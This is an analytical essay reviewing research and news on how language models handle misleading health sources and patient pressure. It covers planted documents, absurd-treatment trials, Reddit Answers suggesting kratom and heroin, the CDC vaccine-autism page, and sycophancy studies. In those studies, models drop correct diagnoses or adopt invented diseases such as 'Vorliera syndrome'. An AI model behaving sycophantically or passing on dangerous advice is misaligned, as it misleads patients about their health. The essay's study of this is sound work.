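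The Mount Sinai prompts also asked models to look for errors, which patients rarely do. Someone who pastes in a discharge note is more likely to ask what it means. The research-system experiment suggests how much an instruction to look for errors could matter. Zhu and colleagues kept a planted document only if five models, each with access to a search engine, had all judged it misleading. Three of those five models then ran the research systems that adopted the false conclusions in more than half of reports. A model could therefore repeat a falsehood in a report even though it had recognised it when asked to check. Telling the systems at the outset to verify their evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

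Ordinary use may therefore be riskier than the 46.1% suggests, but it is hard to say by how much, because repeating a claim doesn't always mean accepting it. A faithful summary of a discharge note has to mention the cold milk, but patients also need a warning in it that the advice looks wrong and that they should check it with the hospital.

### A real trial of an absurd treatment

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, each accompanied by reports of the relevant randomised trials. They replaced every mention of the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a dangerous substance, and left the rest almost unchanged. A trial of a blood-pressure drug could become a trial of bowling balls or mustard gas but keep all its original numbers.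 Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and the largest version of Llama 3.1, had to say whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or whether the answer was uncertain.

Without the trial reports, models chose "uncertain" more often for the absurd treatments than for the real ones, so they had some relevant knowledge. With the reports, their answers were nearly the same whether the treatment was a drug or a bowling ball. When the prompt urged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average. In some settings, up to 80% of answers about toxic substances did not indicate that anything was wrong. One model guessed that a "SIM card" might be a flat, absorbable material. Larger models were no better at detecting these problems, and neither was the model with extra medical training.

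Mo and colleagues also examined a small model's internal representations as it processed a report on a trial of toasters. At first, the model represented "toaster" as a household object. After about six mentions, the representation was nearly indistinguishable from that of a real treatment. Random medical text with the word scattered through it did not have this effect, so the coherent trial report seems to have caused the change.

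The models' answers can be defended, because the questions ask what the given studies found, and a student who worked out the result for the "bowling ball" group would have answered correctly. Mo and colleagues accept that models should normally follow the documents they receive, since that is the purpose of retrieval. But a doctor reading the same report would at least remark on the bowling ball. Tayebi Arasteh found that models are also poor at stating how strong the evidence for a claim is. A model that can't grade evidence has little to judge a document by except whether it looks like a trial. The internal traces of evidence strength in that study were no clearer in larger models and were weakest in those trained to reason at length.

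### When real health pages disagree

These studies planted artificial documents. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) instead used real web pages that give opposite answers to 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. It contains 920 pairs of pages, each with one page that agrees with the scientific evidence and one that doesn't.

GPT-4o answered 77.5% correctly with no page to read. The right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so always answering "no" would have scored nearly as well. The correct page raised its accuracy to 97.5%, and the wrong page lowered it to 64.5%. With both pages, it scored 94.5% when the correct one came first and 81.1% when the wrong one did. The model could usually pick the better page, but its accuracy varied by 13 points with the order of the pages, which has nothing to do with the evidence.

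Smaller models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.9% without any page, but only between 54% and 60% with both. A version of the same model with further medical training scored about 80% with both pages. Medical training evidently doesn't have a consistent effect, though. Medical models did poorly in the Mount Sinai study, and a second medical model that Zhang and colleagues tested was easier to mislead with a wrong page than the general model it came from. The models were also instructed to answer from the pages provided, which probably made them more likely to follow a bad one.

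### Recognising the better source without using it

*The SMeL Test* measures whether models act on what they have learned about sources. Its documents imitate real publications, from the *Encyclopedia Britannica* to 4chan, and have matching web addresses, but they describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. The models receive instructions to ignore unreliable sources. The table gives the error rates for three models from 2024 and 2025.

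| Task and error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4chan has an answer, and the model repeats it | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| *Britannica* and Reddit disagree, and the model fails to give *Britannica*'s answer | 27.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| The model writes a summary and includes the fact found only on Reddit | 60.2% | 57.3% | 60.8% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, almost always chose the encyclopedia when the sources disagreed. When 4chan was the only source, o3 nearly always repeated its content, despite the instruction to say "I don't know". All the models could identify the better sources when asked. Gemini's reasoning once identified a piece of fan fiction as not factual, but its summary still included a grant programme from the story.

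The Reddit row is open to dispute because Reddit posts are often right, so including one is not always a mistake. The 4chan row is more worrying for health. A patient with a rare symptom may ask a question that is answered only on a forum, leaving the model no better source to choose.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) offers a small piece of evidence on whether a model does better when it has to judge its sources before answering. The method splits an answer into separate claims, checks each one against every retrieved document and flags those that some documents support and others contradict. The model then answers again with the conflicts pointed out. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When the model also assessed the trustworthiness of each document first, accuracy reached 85.19%,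 a further gain of roughly one right answer on a test with several hundred questions.

Liu and colleagues present this as a preliminary trial with a single model, so a better method might still bring a larger benefit. But the result fits the SMeL findings, in which a correct judgement about a source often didn't affect the answer. In one mistake they describe, a model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are banned. After the check, it changed its answer, citing several authoritative-looking documents that said chewing gum was illegal.

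### Trusting the badge and counting the copies

The gum documents misled the model because they looked official and there were many of them. More often, the official-looking documents disagree with the more numerous ones. A model that favors official-looking documents will accept one over everything else, including common sense, while a model that goes by the number of documents will accept many forum posts over the one document based on a trial. A simple rule that reduces either error tends to increase the other.

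Suppose a search returns a hospital leaflet with a mistake in it, nine posts that copy one blogger, and a systematic review. Giving institutions more weight protects the patient from the blogger but makes the leaflet's mistake more persuasive. Treating all documents alike reduces the leaflet's influence but favors whoever published the most pages. ConflictScore has this second problem because it treats all documents equally, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. One of its measures is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim. If the relevant documents are the nine posts and a review that contradicts them, the blogger's claim scores 1 in 10 and looks almost uncontested.

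A better rule would start from the observations behind each document. The nine posts go back to one person's experience, so they should count once. The leaflet should count for as much as the studies it relies on, which may be a lot or nothing. The review should count the most.

The same rule would sometimes favour the forum. If nine patients who have never read each other's posts all describe dizziness after starting a new drug, they have made nine independent observations, and a leaflet that doesn't list dizziness is weak evidence against them. After the repetition training that Schuster and colleagues devised, the student treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above a single table. This is the right response to copied posts, but it could also lead a model to discount patients who each noticed the same side effect for themselves.

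## Search and chat products that pass on forum posts, clinic websites and official pages

Search and chat products use a search system to pick documents from whatever people have published, including pages designed to attract search traffic, whereas researchers choose the documents a model receives in a laboratory test. Since 2025, these products have given people dangerous advice drawn from forum posts and sent them to clinics selling unproven treatments. In November 2025, a national health agency rewrote one of its pages to contradict the evidence, which is the hardest case for any simple rule about which sources to trust.

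### Google's digest of other patients' advice

In March 2025 Google announced "What People Suggest", a search feature that used AI to sort online discussions of a health problem into themes. According to TechSpot, it was available on phones in the US and drew on sites such as Reddit, Quora and X. Google's example was someone with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Removes "What People Suggest" Health SERP Feature* (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that people want reliable information from experts but "also value hearing from others who have similar experiences".

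That is a good argument in the arthritis example. A trial can show whether exercise eases arthritis on average, but trial reports seldom include instructions for gripping a dumbbell with swollen fingers. People who have managed it know how, and their experience may be the best evidence available. Their experience is much weaker evidence that a supplement slows the disease. A digest of "what people suggest" can easily put both kinds of advice in one list.

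Citing three people familiar with the decision, the Guardian reported on 16 March 2026 that Google had dropped its What People Suggest search feature, according to KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*. Google confirmed the removal, telling reporters that it had happened months earlier as part of a "broader simplification" of the search page and had nothing to do with quality or safety. Nobody appears to have published a test of the feature's accuracy, so its removal is poor evidence that it gave bad advice. Google is still adding AI health tools. Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes ‘What People Suggest,’ Expands Health AI Tools* notes that it announced an AI "Ask" button for some health videos on YouTube at about the same time.

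### Kratom and heroin on Reddit

Reddit Answers is Reddit's AI tool for answering questions using posts on the site. In October 2025, a volunteer moderator was reading a thread on r/FamilyMedicine in the mobile app when it showed "Related Answers", including one titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids". That answer suggested kratom, a herbal extract, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. Although it was offered as an alternative to opioids, kratom acts on the same receptors, and the US Food and Drug Administration warns that it can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

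According to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin for pain*, Reddit Answers suggested that people with chronic pain stop their current prescriptions and take high doses of kratom. A moderator then asked it other medical questions. Its advice on fever in a newborn mixed correct steps with potentially dangerous ones, and another answer suggested heroin for chronic pain.

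The kratom answer is arguably a worse failure than the heroin answer, though the headlines were about heroin. It appeared without anyone asking for it, next to a discussion in a family medicine forum, where a reader could easily have taken it for a doctor's advice. The heroin answer appears to have followed a question about heroin, and British doctors do prescribe the drug, as diamorphine, for severe pain. That answer was bad because of how it was supported. Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids* describes it as highlighting users' positive experiences.

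Moderators could not switch the answers off or report a dangerous one. Within days, Reddit stopped showing Related Answers on sensitive topics alongside posts, but it did not announce any change to how the tool uses posts about health. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) found that r/FamilyMedicine still had a notice at the top of its page urging users to disregard all of the tool's answers.

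Someone who reads a forum post praising heroin can also see the replies, the votes and perhaps the writer's later posts about addiction. A summary removes these, and with them some protection against bad advice. Engadget adds that the tool seems badly equipped to handle sarcasm. Because people killed by heroin can't post, even a perfect summary would draw on a biased sample.

Patients' accounts can still be useful to a search product. It could show posts about living with a condition, such as the advice on dumbbells, together with their replies. Before showing a post that recommends a treatment, such as the advice on kratom, it could check the recommendation against a clinical source.

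### Stem-cell clinics among the sources

Clinics have something to sell, even if their websites look more respectable than forums. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which the university's researchers asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells and autism, cerebral palsy or Alzheimer's disease, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They tested 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and the answers contained 5,025 links. The results appeared in a BMJ journal in November.

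Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, or nearly 1,200. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9%, community organisations for 9.7%, and government and other public institutions for only 3.7%.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini (Google) | 28% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4% |
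| Grok (xAI) | 0.8% |

The most useful part of the result is the variation in the share of clinic links across the six chatbots. All six had the same web to draw on, so searching it does not have to produce a high share. The university does not explain the differences, which could come from the search engine behind each chatbot, the way the model picks among results, or both.

About 17% of the for-profit links, some 200, led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells and that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. If so, the chatbots cited pages written by people with no particular knowledge of the subject.

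This problem is older than chatbots. The Niche's *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024), a post on a stem-cell blog, complained that Google's ordinary search had for years treated for-profit clinics as the experts, often ranking them level with or above the US National Institutes of Health. A chatbot that searches the web can inherit such a ranking, but its users see less of it than they would on a page of search results, where they can at least compare the clinic with the other results. Jeremy Snyder, who led the Simon Fraser study, said chatbots present information as "a sort of ground truth with a little link".

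Clinic websites can also present lay health advice as medical information. *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama* describes an October 2025 search that found six businesses in Panama, each advertising six to ten unproven stem-cell treatments for conditions including autism and cerebral palsy. The researchers found patient testimonials on the businesses' websites and social media. A mother's story that her son began to speak after an infusion is the same evidence on a clinic's page as on Reddit, but a system that sorts sources by type would probably classify the clinic's page as coming from a medical provider.

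The main weakness of the Simon Fraser figures is that they count links without measuring what the answers said. A chatbot could cite a clinic as an example of a business making unsupported claims. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports a separate measurement of accuracy. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, ten questions on each of five subjects (stem cells, vaccines, cancer, nutrition and athletic performance). They rated half of the answers problematic. Those chatbots are now old, and the figure is for all five subjects combined.

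There is better evidence that sales material can change what a model recommends. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A clinic's page found through search has no such label, so it might well have a larger effect, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

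### The CDC rewrites a page

A cautious developer might tell a chatbot to trust government health sites. Until November 2025, that would have worked for one of the most common health questions in the US, whether vaccines cause autism. The old version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page said that studies had found no link between autism and vaccines or any vaccine ingredient.

On 19 November 2025 the CDC changed the text of its page on vaccines and autism. The first key point was now that the agency's earlier denial of a link was "not an evidence-based claim", because no research had excluded a role for infant vaccines. The second was that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee,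 Bill Cassidy, who had cast the deciding vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment as health secretary.

Kennedy told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, KFF Health News reports. CDC officials told reporters that political appointees had made it without input from the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Cassidy, a doctor, responded the next day that childhood vaccines "will not cause autism". A spokesman for Kennedy's department defended the new text in an email to the Los Angeles Times (2025) and repeated the claim about ignored studies.

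The CDC's page on autism and vaccines changed again in July 2026. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the edits satisfied Cassidy enough for him to back the nominee for CDC director. On the edited page, the claim that vaccines do not cause autism was still described as not evidence-based. The department had also promised new research on the causes of autism, but by August it had yet to produce evidence of a link with vaccines, according to Seitz and Armour (2026) in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*.

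### What the studies found

Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes a statement by the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who counts more than 40 high-quality studies of childhood vaccines and autism since 1998, by independent researchers in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. But the evidence is more direct for some vaccines than for others, and the CDC's revised page relies heavily on that difference.

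| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine | Large cohort studies and several reviews | No association, with high strength of evidence |
| Thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | A 2004 review and nine studies that the CDC funded or ran | No link |
| Total antigens (the substances that provoke an immune response) in the first two years | A 2013 CDC study | Same in children with and without autism |
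| Aluminium in vaccines | A Danish study of 1.2 million children | No association |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine (DTaP) | Reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 | Too little evidence to accept or reject a link |

One of the MMR studies followed more than 650,000 Danish children, of whom about 6,500 were diagnosed with autism. The estimated risk was 7% lower in vaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 2% higher. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, but if about 1 in 100 children would be diagnosed anyway, a 2% increase would mean two more diagnoses per 10,000 children. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) notes that the revised page does not cite this study in its summary of the MMR evidence.

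The revised page is right that reviewers found little direct evidence on DTaP, but it then treats the lack of studies as a reason to doubt vaccines. A lack of studies isn't evidence for or against a link. By the page's standard, the CDC could not say that teething rings do not cause autism. The findings on antigens, thimerosal and aluminium are also relevant to infant vaccines, since they cover the parts people most often blame.

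On aluminium, the page cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders overall, but highlights a supplementary figure in which the risk of Asperger's syndrome rose 67% per milligram among children born in certain years. Researchers who compare many conditions and groups should expect about one in twenty comparisons to produce such a result by chance under the usual test. The objection that the MMR evidence is all observational is accurate, but most of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is observational too.

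### Did chatbots change their answers?

Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, told KFF Health News that the new page "will be cited as evidence". It is unclear whether chatbots have cited it this way, and no published study appears to have compared their answers before and after the change.

*When Machines Get It Wrong (2026)*, released two months after the change, found that leading models endorsed myths about autism significantly more often than a sample of people did. It covers autism myths in general, so its results cannot be attributed to the CDC. Voice for Liberty's *Updated* describes a single case, in which a blogger assessed the revised page with help from Claude and concluded that the original had been accurate. Asking for an evaluation of a page invites criticism of it in a way that a parent's question about whether vaccines cause autism does not.

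CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment published in *Science*, in which researchers divided 2,989 US adults into three groups and gave one the old text of the CDC page and another the revised text. The revised text made vaccines seem less safe. The experiment could easily be adapted for chatbots. An experimenter could ask a model the same question with the old page, the revised page or no page in its context, and then repeat the test with the revised text attributed to an anonymous blog. If the model accepted the text when it was attributed to the CDC but rejected it when it was attributed to the blog, the difference would be due to the agency's name.

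Surveys can't show whether chatbots lead people to believe false health claims. In a 2026 KFF poll, 35% of people who used chatbots for health information at least weekly believed that the MMR vaccine causes autism, compared with 20% of those who never did, according to HealthDay's *New KFF poll reveals who is most likely to endorse vaccine myths*. The difference remained after KFF adjusted for age, education, party and other factors. But people who distrust doctors may be more likely to ask a chatbot, and the pattern for social media was almost the same.

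### Trusting the domain or trusting the reviews

A chatbot that trusted government domains would have given the wrong answer about vaccines and autism as soon as its search picked up the revised page. Teaching it to trust individual pages instead of whole domains would not have prevented this, because the CDC replaced the text at the same web address. Trusting the domain also did not lead to a single answer, because the site contradicted itself. Patient Care (2025) noted two days later that another CDC page still said studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism".

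An obvious objection is that the developer chose the wrong rule. A chatbot could instead rely on systematic reviews and check whether bodies that do not answer to the same authority agree with them. That rule would have worked. Even the revised page includes the main reviews' finding of no association between MMR and autism "with a high strength of evidence", and the newest review it cites dates from 2021. A chatbot that read only this page, but gave those reviews more weight than the text around them, would still have told a parent that MMR does not cause autism.

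It would have given a more careful answer about DTaP than either version of the page, explaining that reviewers found too few direct studies to settle the question and that research on the ingredients had found no link. The old page was easier to attack later because it did not mention the shortage of direct studies.

Checking whether health bodies agree helps protect against an order from one official, provided the bodies are independent. The CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health all belong to Kennedy's department, so three matching statements from them in 2026 would deserve little more weight than one. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the health agencies of other countries do not report to him. Their agreement is evidence that several groups of experts with different employers interpret the data the same way, though it adds no new data about vaccines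 because they mostly read the same studies.

Agreement among health authorities can still mislead. In early 2020 both the CDC and the World Health Organization advised against masks for healthy people in general, and both reversed their advice within months. Reviews are also slow, and for a new drug or a rare disease there may be none. Someone also has to decide which authorities count. A parent who believes that health authorities have buried the evidence will not accept a list of them as an answer. Showing that parent the studies, including how large an effect they can't rule out, is more likely to help.

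The government page remains the right source for questions the government itself decides, such as which vaccines the US currently recommends or whether a regulator has recalled a batch. Seitz and Armour report that officials were working in August 2026 to carry out a presidential order on childhood vaccines, so a chatbot needs the official site to describe the current schedule correctly. It also needs the reviews to explain whether the reasons given for changing the schedule are sound.

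## Patients who reject the doctor's diagnosis and press the model to agree

In August 2024 an oncologist in Seattle told Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in his seventies, that it was time to start treating his leukaemia. Riley wanted to think about it, and by his next appointment he was convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which a slow-growing leukaemia turns into an aggressive cancer, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. His blood tests and scans showed no sign of the transformation. Riley routinely asked several AI tools about his cancer, according to Rosenbluth's New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026). His favourite was Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with citations.

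Riley knew that these tools make mistakes, so he often read the papers they cited. In the summer of 2025 his son Ben, who writes a newsletter about AI, sent Perplexity's report to two of the researchers it cited. One found that it relied on studies only loosely related to the question and did not recognise its summary of his own work. Both urged Riley to listen to his oncologist. Riley agreed to treatment only when his health was failing, paused it after a few infusions because he felt too frail, and died that December.

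Ben Riley does not think AI killed his father, Joe. In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, he writes that Joe feared hospitals and might have found other research to justify staying away. Joe had been sceptical of medicine for decades, since an illness that doctors never explained ended his career. The kind of mistake the AI made is also unclear. Ben says Perplexity told Joe he had Richter's transformation, which would be an ordinary error, but it may instead have agreed with an idea Joe raised himself.

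The second possibility is medical sycophancy, in which a model shifts from the correct answer towards a user's false medical claim. The published accounts don't include the full conversations, so readers can't tell which occurred. To separate the two in an experiment, researchers need a case with a known answer and a user who makes a false claim but adds no new facts, because a model should revise its answer when it receives information about a new symptom.

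### One case, five beliefs

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 1,391 cases with known diagnoses, 527 from US medical licensing questions and 864 from harder case reports, and rewrote each one in the patient's voice. A model playing the doctor read each case and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then replied three times without adding clinical facts, and the doctor model gave a new list after each reply.

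In most conversations the patient argued for a particular belief, which the researchers set at one of five levels:

- the correct diagnosis
- a near miss, taken from the wrong answers to the original question
- a real but unrelated disease
- a problem with an unrelated organ
- an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome"

Four kinds of patient argued for these beliefs. One was anxious and had read about the disease on forums, one could not face the model's diagnosis, one had consulted other chatbots, and one claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had repeatedly dismissed. Two control patients had no belief of their own. One asked only practical questions, and the other kept saying something didn't feel right.

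In one case, a 60-year-old man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years described breathlessness and a chest X-ray showing scarring. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 correctly listed silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust, as its first diagnosis. The patient said silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", which does not exist. Gemma moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of its list and, after the next message, raised its confidence in that diagnosis to 5 out of 5.

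Across the nine models, the patient's false belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a near miss. The near-miss rate was much lower for Claude Sonnet 5 (10.7%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (15.7%). According to Manoranjan and colleagues, these are the free models behind the two most widely used chat assistants, so their figures are probably the most relevant to patients.

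Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, while Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations and Gemma in 50.0%. Four of the seven open-weight models accepted invented diseases more often than real but unrelated ones. One possible reason is that a real disease has known symptoms, which the case can contradict, whereas nothing in a model's training data contradicts an invented disease.

The scoring may make Gemma look a little worse than it was. Gemma put "Vorliera Syndrome (Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis)" at the top of its list, attaching the patient's term to a real lung disease, and the researchers counted this as adopting the invented disease. If they had not counted such answers, Gemma's rate of adopting invented diseases on the exam cases would have been 17.8 percentage points lower. Still, the patient had given Gemma no reason to prefer any other disease to silicosis.

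Extra medical training helped here, unlike in the Mount Sinai study. MedGemma, a medical version of the same Gemma model, adopted invented diseases about half as often as the original, though still in 26.2% of conversations.

### Doubt without a rival diagnosis

In 19.5% of conversations, models replaced their leading diagnosis with a third one that neither they nor the patient had put first. This was nearly as common as adopting the patient's belief, so counting only those adoptions misses many of the changes. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis had changed for any reason after three replies.

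| Model | Practical questions only | Doubt, no disease named | Near miss named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2% | 63.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5% | 42.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 48.2% | 39.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.7% | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.2% | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5% | 78.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
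| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 76.4% | 59.5% |

When the patient simply disagreed, models changed their leading diagnosis in an average of 65.0% of conversations. Every model except MedGemma did this more often than when the patient argued for a near miss. The first column, where the patient accepted the diagnosis, rules out the simplest explanation, that models change their lists whenever someone asks for a new one. Mistral is the exception, since it changed its diagnosis in most of those conversations too.

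Changing a diagnosis because a patient says "something about that doesn't feel right" is hard to defend as caution. The objection offers no reason to favour any other disease, so the model is responding only to the patient's dissatisfaction. When the patient names another disease, the model can check it against the symptoms. That may be why models kept their diagnosis more often in those cases, although Manoranjan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

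The models were less likely to drop diagnoses they were more certain of, but they still dropped many of them when patients objected. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 6.6% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence when the patient asked practical questions, but 42.0% when the patient expressed doubt. These ratings are a poor measure of certainty because the models gave almost every leading diagnosis a 4 or a 5. The researchers therefore also measured certainty in six open-weight models by the probability each model gave its diagnosis before writing anything. When patients disagreed without giving a reason, these models dropped 46.0% of the diagnoses they were most certain of and 75.3% of those they were least certain of.

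On the exam cases, three rounds of argument for a near-miss diagnosis reduced accuracy by 11 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 60.3% to 48.9% and Luna from 43.4% to 31.3%. For every model except Gemma, at least 70% of the changes came right after the first objection, so a patient doesn't have to be especially persistent to change a model's answer.

The researchers switched off the models' optional reasoning modes, and a chatbot that reasons at length before answering might do better or worse. The cases also contained far more clinical detail than most patients would type. A vaguer description would make the first diagnosis less certain and give the model better reasons to reconsider it.

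### A history of dismissal

The patient who claimed to have a rare disease and a history of being dismissed was the most persuasive. Models adopted this patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations on average, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three patients who argued for a belief. Llama-3.1-8B adopted the rare-disease belief most often, at 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 least often, at 9.3%.

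The persona resembles Joe Riley, who also had decades of unexplained illness and suspected a rare complication. Its instructions combine distrust of doctors with claims of months of research, medical terms, an insistence that population statistics don't apply to this case, a prediction that the AI will behave like every other doctor, and finally an appeal to outside support. Any of these could have caused the difference. No study described here has varied distrust by itself, so these results don't establish that distrust makes a model give in.

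The model also played the doctor in these cases, so the patients were rejecting its opinion rather than a human doctor's diagnosis. Riley already had a diagnosis from a specialist who had examined him and seen his scans. A chatbot might treat that diagnosis as evidence and hold to it more firmly than to its own guess. It might also give it up more easily, since agreeing with the patient would not mean contradicting its own earlier answer. An experiment could test this by giving a model the same case with and without an oncologist's diagnosis, and each version with and without a single sentence about past dismissal.

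*SycoEval-EM* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the style of persuasion matters much. In 1,875 simulated emergency visits, patients pressed 20 models for scans, opioids and other tests or treatments that doctors try to avoid when unnecessary. Every persuasion tactic succeeded at about the same rate, between 30.0% and 36.0%, while the models ranged from never giving in to always giving in. But asking for a scan is different from claiming to have a disease, because a doctor may agree to an unnecessary scan without believing it will find anything. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) also found frequent unsafe agreement, using 600 five-turn dialogues about treatment demands, self-care and symptoms.

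All of these patients were simulated. A real patient might accept a good explanation after one objection or mention a symptom that changes the diagnosis. The simulated patients in the main experiment had instructions to do neither.

### Does it matter when the claim arrives?

A patient can state a false belief in the opening question or wait and use it to challenge the answer. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, compared the two using 500 health questions with answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. A model wrote one plausible false claim for each question, and a doctor checked that the claims were false. Five open-weight models then faced each claim in 48 versions, which varied in four ways:

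- who the user claimed to be (a layperson, medical student, nurse or physician)
- how the user supported the claim (no evidence, one invented study, or invented guidelines and expert agreement)
- whether the claim came with the question or after the model's answer
- whether the model had the correct answer in its instructions

Repeating each version ten times gave 1.2 million trials. The models accepted 6.99% of claims made after a correct answer and 2.53% of claims made alongside the question. Both rates are far below those of Manoranjan and colleagues, but here the questions were easier, the user objected only once, and half of the trials supplied the correct answer. Even when given the correct answer, the models abandoned it after 6.30% of challenges.

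When a user claimed to be a physician, the odds of a model giving in after it had answered were 2.62 times those for a layperson. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. The raw rates, 9.01% and 5.05%, differ less because the odds figure adjusts for differences between questions and models. Medical students were nearly as persuasive as physicians, at 2.19 times the layperson's odds, while nurses were at only 1.23, which is strange if the models were responding to expertise.

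The wording may explain part of the difference. Laypeople introduced the claim with "I read online that", while physicians wrote "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that". The physicians' wording sounds more certain as well as more authoritative, and the laypeople's mentions a source that many readers would distrust. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of authority from that of confidence or source. In the Mount Sinai study, a senior clinician's supposed endorsement had little effect.

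Invented evidence had opposite effects depending on when it appeared.

| Support for the false claim | Gave in, claim with question | Gave in, claim after answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented study | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and expert agreement | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of two models. When invented evidence came after the model had answered, 24.1% of the reasoning sentences assessed the user's claim and evidence, compared with 18.2% when the evidence came with the question. The models may have assessed the evidence more because they had already answered the medical question. They gave in about 77% of the time when more than 40% of their reasoning sentences were about their own earlier answer.

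The wording of the prompts may also explain the last column. The challenge without evidence ended with "Are you sure about your previous answer?", whereas the other two ended by asking the model to reconsider. The first question directs the model to its earlier answer, where its reasoning tended to go wrong. Adding an invented study might have seemed to help partly because doing so also removed that question. Ending all three versions with the same sentence would show whether the wording made a difference.

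The type of question mattered more than the model. Questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk produced false agreement in 16.6% of trials, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for the other categories. The answers are often isolated numbers, such as a disease's prevalence, that a model can't work out from its other medical knowledge. When a user gives a different number, the model may have little to support its original answer.

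### Why an earlier test found the opposite

*SycEval* (Fanous, Koyejo and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models, including ChatGPT-4o, on mathematics and medical questions. On the medical questions, the rate of sycophancy was about 57% whether the user's claim came before or after the model's answer. The overall rate was higher when the claim came first (61.75% against 56.52%), but that difference came from the mathematics questions.

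The two studies also counted different things. Fanous and colleagues counted any change towards the user's position as sycophancy, even from a wrong answer to a right one. The model changed to a right answer in 43.52% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.66%, so about three quarters of what the study called sycophancy corrected an error. Ping and colleagues counted only false claims that the model accepted. When the user challenged an answer the model had already given, they also excluded every trial in which that first answer was wrong.

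The wording of the earlier test, *SycEval*, was a further problem. Objections that came before the answer always named a rival answer, because there was nothing yet to object to, while the two weaker kinds of objection after the answer said only that the model was wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) added the missing version, an objection after the answer that names a rival. Naming a rival raised the rate at which models followed the user in all five of its tests, by an average of 14 to 49 percentage points depending on the test. When objections before and after the answer both named a rival, the order reversed in three of those tests, and models gave in more often after they had answered.

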